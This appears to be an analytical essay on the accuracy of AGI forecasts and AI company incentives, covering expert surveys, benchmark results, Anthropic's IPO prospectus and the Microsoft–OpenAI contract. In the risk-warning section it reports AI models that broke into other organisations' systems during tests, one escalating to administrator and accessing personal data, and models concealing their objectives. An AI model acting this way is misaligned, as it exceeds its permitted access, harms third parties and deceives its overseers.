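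Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that those by experts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Their analysis shows that knowing about AI made no visible difference to the dates people gave. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because most early predictions were informal and had vague targets. Forecasts on questions that have since been settled are a better test of whether expertise helps.

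### A Millennium problem by 2040

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts on how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved when the survey ran, from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

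On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning the speed at some point becomes infinite, and another model translated the proof into Lean. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

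On the question as LEAP asked it, the median expert did reasonably well, giving 60% to something that happened. Someone who said 81% did better by 0.4 bits, and someone who said 30% did worse by one bit. The timing is more embarrassing. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years works out at about 6% a year, since

1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.60.

So the median expert would have put the chance of a solution in the first year at about 6%, or lower if they expected AI to keep improving.

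Events with a 6% chance happen about once in 17 tries, so one early success doesn't prove that the panel was biased. But LEAP's superforecasters made another forecast after Navier–Stokes was solved, and gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was one of those left. The early success wasn't isolated, either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved, alone or with people, within a few months.

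Mathematicians didn't predict it either. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Daniel Litt of Toronto bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and conceded the following year. Anthropic gave the public little warning. In August 2026, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem.

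The wording of a question matters here too. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI that solves a Millennium problem "operating independently" and has the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked alongside Claude and released code rather than a conventional paper, so his proof easily meets LEAP's test but may not meet this one.

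How relevant this is to AGI depends on what one thinks mathematics requires. Proofs, like the software projects Greenblatt tried, are easy for a computer to check, so AI may be unusually good at them. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, LEAP's experts could have greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics but be about right on employment, where the dates they forecast for haven't arrived yet.

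Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would once have named AI solving a Millennium problem as the time to panic. He complains that sceptics now choose a new test each time AI passes the old one. Someone who said twenty years ago that such a proof would need general intelligence has to conclude either that AGI is closer than they thought or that they misunderstood what the proof would need. Either conclusion is a reason to trust their next forecast less.

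### Other settled questions

The Millennium question fits a longer record of forecasts. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. In a survey by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. These respondents were not generally sceptical about AI progress, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030.

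| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
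| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 2022 tournament | Superforecasters 0.32 million tonnes, experts 0.60 million | 0.01 million tonnes | Too fast |

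The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress in the tournament, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The forecasters also greatly overestimated carbon capture and expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

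Several of the misses on AI are less independent than they look, because the tests measure mathematics and programming, and models improved at both together. One surprise therefore counts as several misses. Some misses are also small. LEAP's programming score came from 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* commented that earlier models had each solved only one problem, but not always the same one, so together they had already solved three.

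Even so, the experts keep underestimating how fast AI will improve. In spring 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The experts didn't expect models to reach eight hours until 2030. If the figure doubles every seven months, which is METR's older and slower trend, models will reach eight hours in early 2027.

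The revenue forecast in the AI Digest survey is the most informative one about hype, because customers have no reason to pay a laboratory just to make it look successful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that misreading the question or starting from an outdated figure could explain only part of the respondents' error, since revenue had grown nearly fivefold in a year.

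Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd has a reputation to protect, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports that his own numbers were too low. His comparison doesn't vindicate the leaders' largest claims, because the dates they predicted hadn't arrived.

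Outsiders may also have been slower because they can't see unreleased models, such as the one that solved Navier–Stokes. Some of the leaders' apparent bias may therefore come from having better information.

Forecasters can also have stakes of a different kind. In 2026 the institute summarised a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecaster pool, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. The company may be right, but it would also lose business if customers thought AI could replace its forecasters.

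### Early dates without shares to sell

Some independent forecasters give dates nearly as early as company leaders do. The best known belong to the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

Kokotajlo has since moved his dates in both directions. By late 2025, his estimate for AGI had slipped from about 2027 to about 2030. In early 2026, he moved his median estimate for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Both changed their estimates mainly because the length of the tasks AI could complete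 was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo now thought it doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

FutureSearch, which tracks such forecasts, says that most famous people in AI either give no specific dates or don't update them. Kokotajlo published a later date in 2025, which is more natural for someone following the evidence than for someone raising money.

*AI 2027* came from a group with no AGI to sell, but its forecasts also ran early. In early 2026, the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the story was taking about 18 months. A later update put the pace at 70–90%. The group had also expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did. Forecasts can therefore be biased towards early dates without any fundraising, although a group that exists to warn about AGI does need people to think the warning is urgent.

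Critics can reasonably doubt how independent such forecasters are. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project says it gives a little weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, which is one way for a laboratory's optimism to enter an outside forecast. Agreement among friends is worth less than it seems. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of

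10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent forecasters.

Forecasts by former laboratory staff are also open to doubt, because they may have formed their views while working there. People often join a laboratory because they already expect AGI soon, so those who leave are still a group selected for that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in 2024. He later started an investment fund focused on AI, so he has a stake again.

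People who have worked at AI laboratories don't all predict the same date for AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away and that AI agents were "slop". Two months later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he tried newer agents and compared them to "alien tools". Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, but the mood reversed before he could publish it. He warns that opinion about AI has swung sharply since 2021, partly independently of changes in the technology. These swings affect people whether or not they own shares in AI companies.

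Short-term accuracy can't yet show which camp is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions resolved so far was unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

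## Filings, contracts, spending and warnings: what companies say and do at a cost

Company leaders can show whether they believe their own claims about AGI before the dates they predict arrive, through what they say and do when being wrong would be expensive. Economists call a statement or action a costly signal if someone who didn't believe it would lose a lot by saying or doing it. A forecast on a podcast costs little, but a share-offering document, a contract or a data-centre lease can cost a great deal, though not always to the person making the claim.

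### Anthropic's prospectus beside its leaders' speeches

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Buyers who sue over a false statement in a prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover initial offerings. If Anthropic's leaders had been exaggerating in public, they had good reason not to do so in the prospectus.

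Anthropic's claims became vaguer about dates in its prospectus. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company expected in 2025 that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. The prospectus warnings quoted in the article describe similar dangers but give no date. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage telling investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

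| Subject | Speeches, interviews and policy papers | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Progress may speed up before the company notices |
| Catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Economy | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did |
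| AI that builds AI | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | The business depends on AI that improves AI |

The prospectus was much less modest about how large the change would be. An early version seen by Reuters, and quoted in Gruber's *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), compared it with electricity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the public version closely. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing "advanced AI", a term with no threshold, so no one could accuse the company of missing it.

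This is roughly what one would expect from lawyers, since a buyer could challenge the company over a missed date, but nobody can sue because AI turned out to matter less than electricity. A lawyer would remove a date that Amodei sincerely believed as quickly as one he had made up, so the missing date is only weak evidence that he doubted it. Insisting on keeping the date would have been strong evidence that he believed it.

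The filing was more useful for checking claims about money. In September Gruber had accused Anthropic of feeding the press stories about being profitable that it would never put in writing, but four weeks later it put a version of them in the filing. According to news reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), the company reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, and an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. Treating the net loss as money spent on the race to AGI would therefore overstate that spending by a factor of about ten.

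### What a risk warning costs

Companies that sell shares must list what could go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risks in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's, and calls the paperwork "unusually candid". But the length of these lists mostly reflects how cautious the lawyers were. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, even though hardly anyone thinks quantum computers will end humanity.

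The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic's warnings became more meaningful in its prospectus, where statements carry legal liability. For years before that, talking about extinction had done the company little harm and had set it apart from competitors. The argument is only half right, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out but will struggle to sue over one it listed that never happened. A risk factor therefore shows that the company thought leaving it out would be unwise, not that it thinks the risk is likely.

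A warning of extinction also harms a share price less than one might expect. Suppose an investor choosing between Anthropic shares and a government bond believes a warning that there is a 20% chance AI will kill everyone within ten years. Both investments would be worthless if that happened, so the warning lowers the value of each by a fifth and gives the investor no reason to prefer the bond.

Warnings about its own products cost Anthropic more, because customers can respond by going elsewhere. Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its models have become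 better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

These are statements against interest, which hurt the speaker's finances if believed, so they are good evidence that the incidents happened. They are weaker evidence of unusual honesty, since the law requires companies to disclose facts that matter to investors.

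Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was much less candid than it could have been. He finds that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He and Mills judge the prospectus by different standards. It is alarming compared with other prospectuses, but an investor who had heard Amodei's estimate of 10–25% might find it rather calm.

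### The price of declaring AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received a licence to its technology, but their contract let OpenAI's board declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology. The blog monkfrom.earth describes this as a hedge in case OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI stood to gain if the board declared AGI early, and Microsoft if it did so late or never.

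The companies later agreed on a financial definition. According to Hanna and Bender, the test in a leaked agreement was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. This is easier to argue about in court than "most economically valuable work", but it is a strange measure of intelligence, because a dull program could pass if it had a monopoly and a brilliant one would look like a failure if OpenAI gave it away. The test still requires judgement, since people can disagree for years about whether a system *could* earn that much. The high threshold suited Microsoft, which kept its rights until OpenAI could make a convincing case that a system had met it.

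In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached it. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* reports that Microsoft's rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on this process. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

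Under the new terms, OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but other cloud companies can now sell OpenAI's models too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI products. The Decoder notes that Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder in OpenAI, so widespread belief that AGI is near should help both companies.

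The change offers a rough test of what OpenAI believed. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, the old payments ran until AGI was achieved. OpenAI exchanged that uncertain date for a fixed one, the end of 2030. Suppose OpenAI earns $30 billion a year and owes Microsoft $6 billion of it. If the panel would have verified AGI in the middle of 2028, the new terms cost OpenAI two and a half more years of payments, or $15 billion. If the panel wouldn't have verified it until the end of 2033, the new terms save OpenAI three years of payments, or $18 billion.

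Taken alone, the exchange therefore benefits OpenAI only if AGI is verified after 2030. Sam Altman had said AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. But OpenAI got other things in the same deal, including the cap on payments and the freedom to work with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it. OpenAI might also have expected AGI in 2028 but thought the panel would take years to agree that it had arrived. The deal is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't want to bet heavily on AGI being verified early.

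Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" a little over four months after the clause disappeared. Under the old contract, people would have asked whether OpenAI was about to submit GPT-6 Astra to the panel, and refusing would have been embarrassing. By September he could say it without any contractual consequence. The timing fits the idea that people use a word more freely when doing so has fewer consequences. But Astra was also much better than OpenAI's earlier models, so he might have said the same under the old contract.

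### Whose money is at risk

Sarma and colleagues count investment among the more informative inputs to a forecast because it reflects bets by informed people with "skin in the game". They also note that this evidence is circular, since the biggest investors make the boldest claims. A forecaster who raises their estimate because Altman says AGI is near, and again because OpenAI is spending billions on it, may be counting the same belief twice. The investment is independent evidence only if the investors formed their own view.

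Anthropic has made commitments that would hurt it financially if it were wrong. Reuters reported $518 billion in computing and infrastructure obligations from the early version of the prospectus. Mills gives $750 billion from the public version, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so $800 billion is nearly twelve years' revenue. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements.

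This is good evidence that Anthropic expects much higher sales, but weaker evidence about AGI. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, and a company growing at anything like that speed would need far more computing power even if its leaders thought AGI was thirty years away. Gruber argues that the offering made sense only for someone who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to superintelligence. But the offer price valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and an investor could pay that for fast growth in business software without any view on superintelligence.

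If the forecast is wrong, most of the loss falls on people other than the forecaster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so outsiders have put in far more than the company has used. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share that carries no claim on profits, so we can't infer from their control how much of their own wealth is at stake. Existing shareholders could also sell in the offering. The fraction of their holding that each leader sold matters, because a founder who sells half their shares stands to lose much less if the forecast is wrong than one who keeps them all.

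Investors risk their clients' money, which restrains exaggeration. It is hard to raise tens of billions of dollars for something that obviously won't work. But an investor may buy a stake even while thinking AGI is unlikely. If the stake would return thirty times its cost with AGI and nothing without it, the investor profits on average as long as the probability of AGI is above about 3%. Many later buyers will be index funds, which buy whatever is in the index regardless of AGI's prospects.

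Some of the money also returns to investors. Directions on Microsoft reports that at about the time Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's AI chips. If Amazon earns back part of its investment from OpenAI's orders, it is risking less than $50 billion on OpenAI's success. Anthropic has similar ties to its competitors. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's large customers include SpaceX and Microsoft, which also develop AI.

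An outsider would learn more from spending that makes sense only if AGI comes soon. Even a sceptic could buy a data centre fairly safely if it could be rented to ordinary customers. A laboratory that turned away paying customers to use the same chips for automated research would be giving up certain revenue for a possible breakthrough, and its leaders would probably do that only if they took their own forecasts seriously.

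### Do warnings of catastrophe impress investors?

The technology critic Paris Marx argues that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe help them impress investors, because people will pay a lot for a share in a product that might be powerful enough to end civilisation. Hanna and Bender make the related argument that talk of either the promise or the threat of AGI distracts people from the problems AI companies cause now.

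Investors themselves provide some evidence for this. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so one might have expected these warnings to alarm its bankers.

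In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked people in finance about fears of an AI catastrophe. An analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P told her that the end of civilisation didn't really come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that the danger, if anything, helped AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. He added that companies want this kind of attention when they are presenting their shares to investors.

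But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting other shareholders' ownership. Mark Malek, who manages investments at Siebert, worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

Peck's article shows how a warning could raise a share price, but it consists of a few people's opinions. Measuring the effect would require comparing the price of Anthropic's privately traded shares just before and after each warning, and allowing for other news. Even a price rise wouldn't settle whether the warnings were honest, because a company can profit from a warning and still be right.

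The idea that machines might take over is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. AI companies didn't invent the warning to sell shares, but they could have chosen to repeat it for that reason.

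People who gain little or nothing from AI shares say similar things. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has no commercial model to sell. Coxon's case is even stronger. He joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, attracted by its reputation for safety, and left two months before the offering. Technology companies usually give staff their shares gradually over several years, so he probably gave up a good deal of money by leaving. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed his warning, but weaker evidence that he was right, since former laboratory staff are a selected group.

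Many critics who say that Anthropic profits from its warnings also think the danger is real. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed around the time of the share offering, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build the technology it warns about. The signatories range from Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, to Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Both can agree with the statement because it is about how Anthropic uses the warning, and a company can raise money with a true warning. Some of the other signatories run AI companies, so they gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

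### Warnings that led to losses

Timing alone doesn't help much in judging Anthropic's warnings. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company filed confidential papers for its offering on 1 June 2026 and published what the newsletter describes as the case for pausing AI on 4 June. Whether that looks convenient or reckless depends on whether warnings attract investors or frighten them. Publishing a warning so soon after the filing does count against the novelty trap, in which organisations play down risks while seeking money.

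Anthropic's dispute with the US military is better evidence because the company lost business over it. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War declared the company a risk to its supply chain. By June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but another upheld the designation in September.

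A company that only pretended to care about misuse would probably have given in. Anthropic may also have gained customers and recruits by refusing, though it warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decided. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up money over how people use its models, but it isn't direct evidence of how soon Anthropic expects powerful AI.

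Amodei's calls for regulation are harder to interpret. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A December Axios article, *AI leaders beg*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

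Sacks has a point, since a laboratory worth more than a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can. A rule that makes everyone wait also helps whoever is ahead when it starts. On the other hand, the rules would apply to Anthropic from the first day, and the power to block training could stop its most valuable project. Amodei's motives would be easier to judge if he supported a rule that clearly restricted Anthropic more than its competitors, such as a limit on how much of its safety research a laboratory can hand to AI. Anthropic says its models already do a growing share of that work.

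### The training delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

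In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay makes the world very little safer.

But an action can do little good and still be a costly signal. Its value as evidence of sincerity depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to competitors' stronger models, so releasing a model late can lose sales. If the delay reduced one later quarter's revenue by 5%, it would cost about $850 million at the third-quarter level. The true cost might be much smaller, because Anthropic could use the spare computing power to serve paying customers in the meantime, but nobody outside the company knows.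 Pausing releases may cost more, since a finished model that customers can't use brings in no money.

The announcement came eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to lower the price at which Anthropic sold them. Lawyers tell companies to avoid big announcements just before an offering, which may explain the timing, though someone who thinks the warnings are marketing will say the company waited until it had the money. But a company that only wanted to look responsible to investors would have gained more by announcing the delay beforehand. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it slowed down a little on its own, which counts slightly in its favour.

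### Where the two accounts differ

If companies warn about AGI mainly to raise money, their warnings should be strongest when investors are listening. If the warnings are mainly sincere, they should depend more on what the technology can do, and companies should keep making some of them even when doing so hurts their business.

| Observation | Marketing account | Sincerity account | Record by December 2026 |
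|---|---|---|---|
| Strength for different audiences | Strongest for investors | About the same for everyone | Weaker in the prospectus than in Amodei's speeches |
| Who warns | Mostly people with shares | Also people who leave or never had any | All of these |
| When warnings increase | Before a fundraising round | After a jump in capability | Both happened in 2026 |
| Preferred rules | Ones that burden competitors more | Ones that bind the company as tightly as anyone | Disputed |
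| Action without competitors | Cheap and well publicised | Sometimes expensive | Lost military work, then a delay of unknown cost |

The first row is a real problem for the marketing account. Lawyers had every reason to let Anthropic describe the danger starkly, and the readers were the people it supposedly wanted to impress. Yet Mowshowitz thinks it tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic seems to have thought that too much talk of extinction would put buyers off, or at least wouldn't help. Ortutay reads the document a little differently, noting that the founders' letter presents the company as a safeguard against the dangers of AI, and that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point.

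OpenAI's share offering, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027, will provide another case. If its leaders' warnings become more frequent in the months before the sale and stop once the shares are trading, without any change in what its models can do, the explanation that the warnings are marketing will be much more plausible. For Anthropic, the harder test would be whether it delays a second time when a competitor is about to overtake it.

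## How a forecaster can correct for the incentive

Most people know to be wary of advice from someone with something to sell. Experiments suggest that they still follow it too closely, and that warning them about the seller's interest can leave them worse off.

### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results. The 147 students were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note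 in large bold type told estimators that the adviser wanted a high guess.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by the estimator | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
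| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when a note disclosed their conflict of interest to the estimator. The note raised the average advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Estimators earned about a fifth less with the note, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

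One flaw in this experiment is that students tended to guess too low. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the inflated advice brought the warned estimators' average almost exactly to that amount, though their individual guesses were further off than those of unwarned estimators. The team therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advice averaged about $204,000 when the adviser had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. This time the warned estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to help them, but the advice they received was worse.

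*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may raise their figures because they expect listeners to discount them, as founders do in the economic models. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their estimate up or down, but this warning made no significant difference. A forecaster should therefore write down their own date for AGI before reading a chief executive's.

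Other researchers have found that disclosure does reduce bias when advisers have reputations to protect or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because the advisers often gave figures outside the range of possible answers. An AI company's claim about a released model resembles the experiments in which lies are exposed. A forecast of AGI in 2030 is more like the coin-jar experiments, because the speaker can always claim to have believed it.

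### Large and small investors

Professionals who hear biased advice every day seem to correct for it better. Stock analysts have reasons to be too positive. "Buy" advice brings in more trades than "sell" advice, and company managers may stop talking to an analyst who criticises them. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined 121,130 recommendations and found that fewer than 5% said "sell" or "strong sell". Analysts were even more positive when their bank had helped the company sell shares or bonds.

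The researchers compared trades above $50,000, which mostly come from institutions, with trades below $20,000, which mostly come from individuals. Large traders didn't buy more than usual after a "buy" recommendation, and they sold after a "hold". Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after "buy" and doing nothing unusual after "hold". They also trusted analysts with a conflict of interest as much as those without one. Investors who followed the recommendations literally did worse than the market.

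Small investors may not know which banks have which clients, but they also paid no special attention to analysts at brokerage firms that never help companies sell shares, even though those firms are easy to identify. Competition didn't solve the problem, since analysts with a conflict of interest became more positive about a company when more analysts covered it.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite earlier work suggesting that the ranking of an analyst's recommendations, and changes in them, carry information even though their general level is too high. The same should hold for a laboratory's forecasts. If a chief executive's dates are always three years early, a change from 2030 to 2029 still means that the executive has become one year more optimistic, because both dates have the same bias.

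### Likelihood ratios

To decide how far a statement should change their mind, a forecaster can estimate how often the speaker would make it if it were true, and how often if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

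Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has built a system that can replace its own researchers. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The laboratory then announces that it has built one. It would make this announcement 90% of the time if the claim were true, but because it is raising money, it would also make the announcement 60% of the time if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 raises them to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

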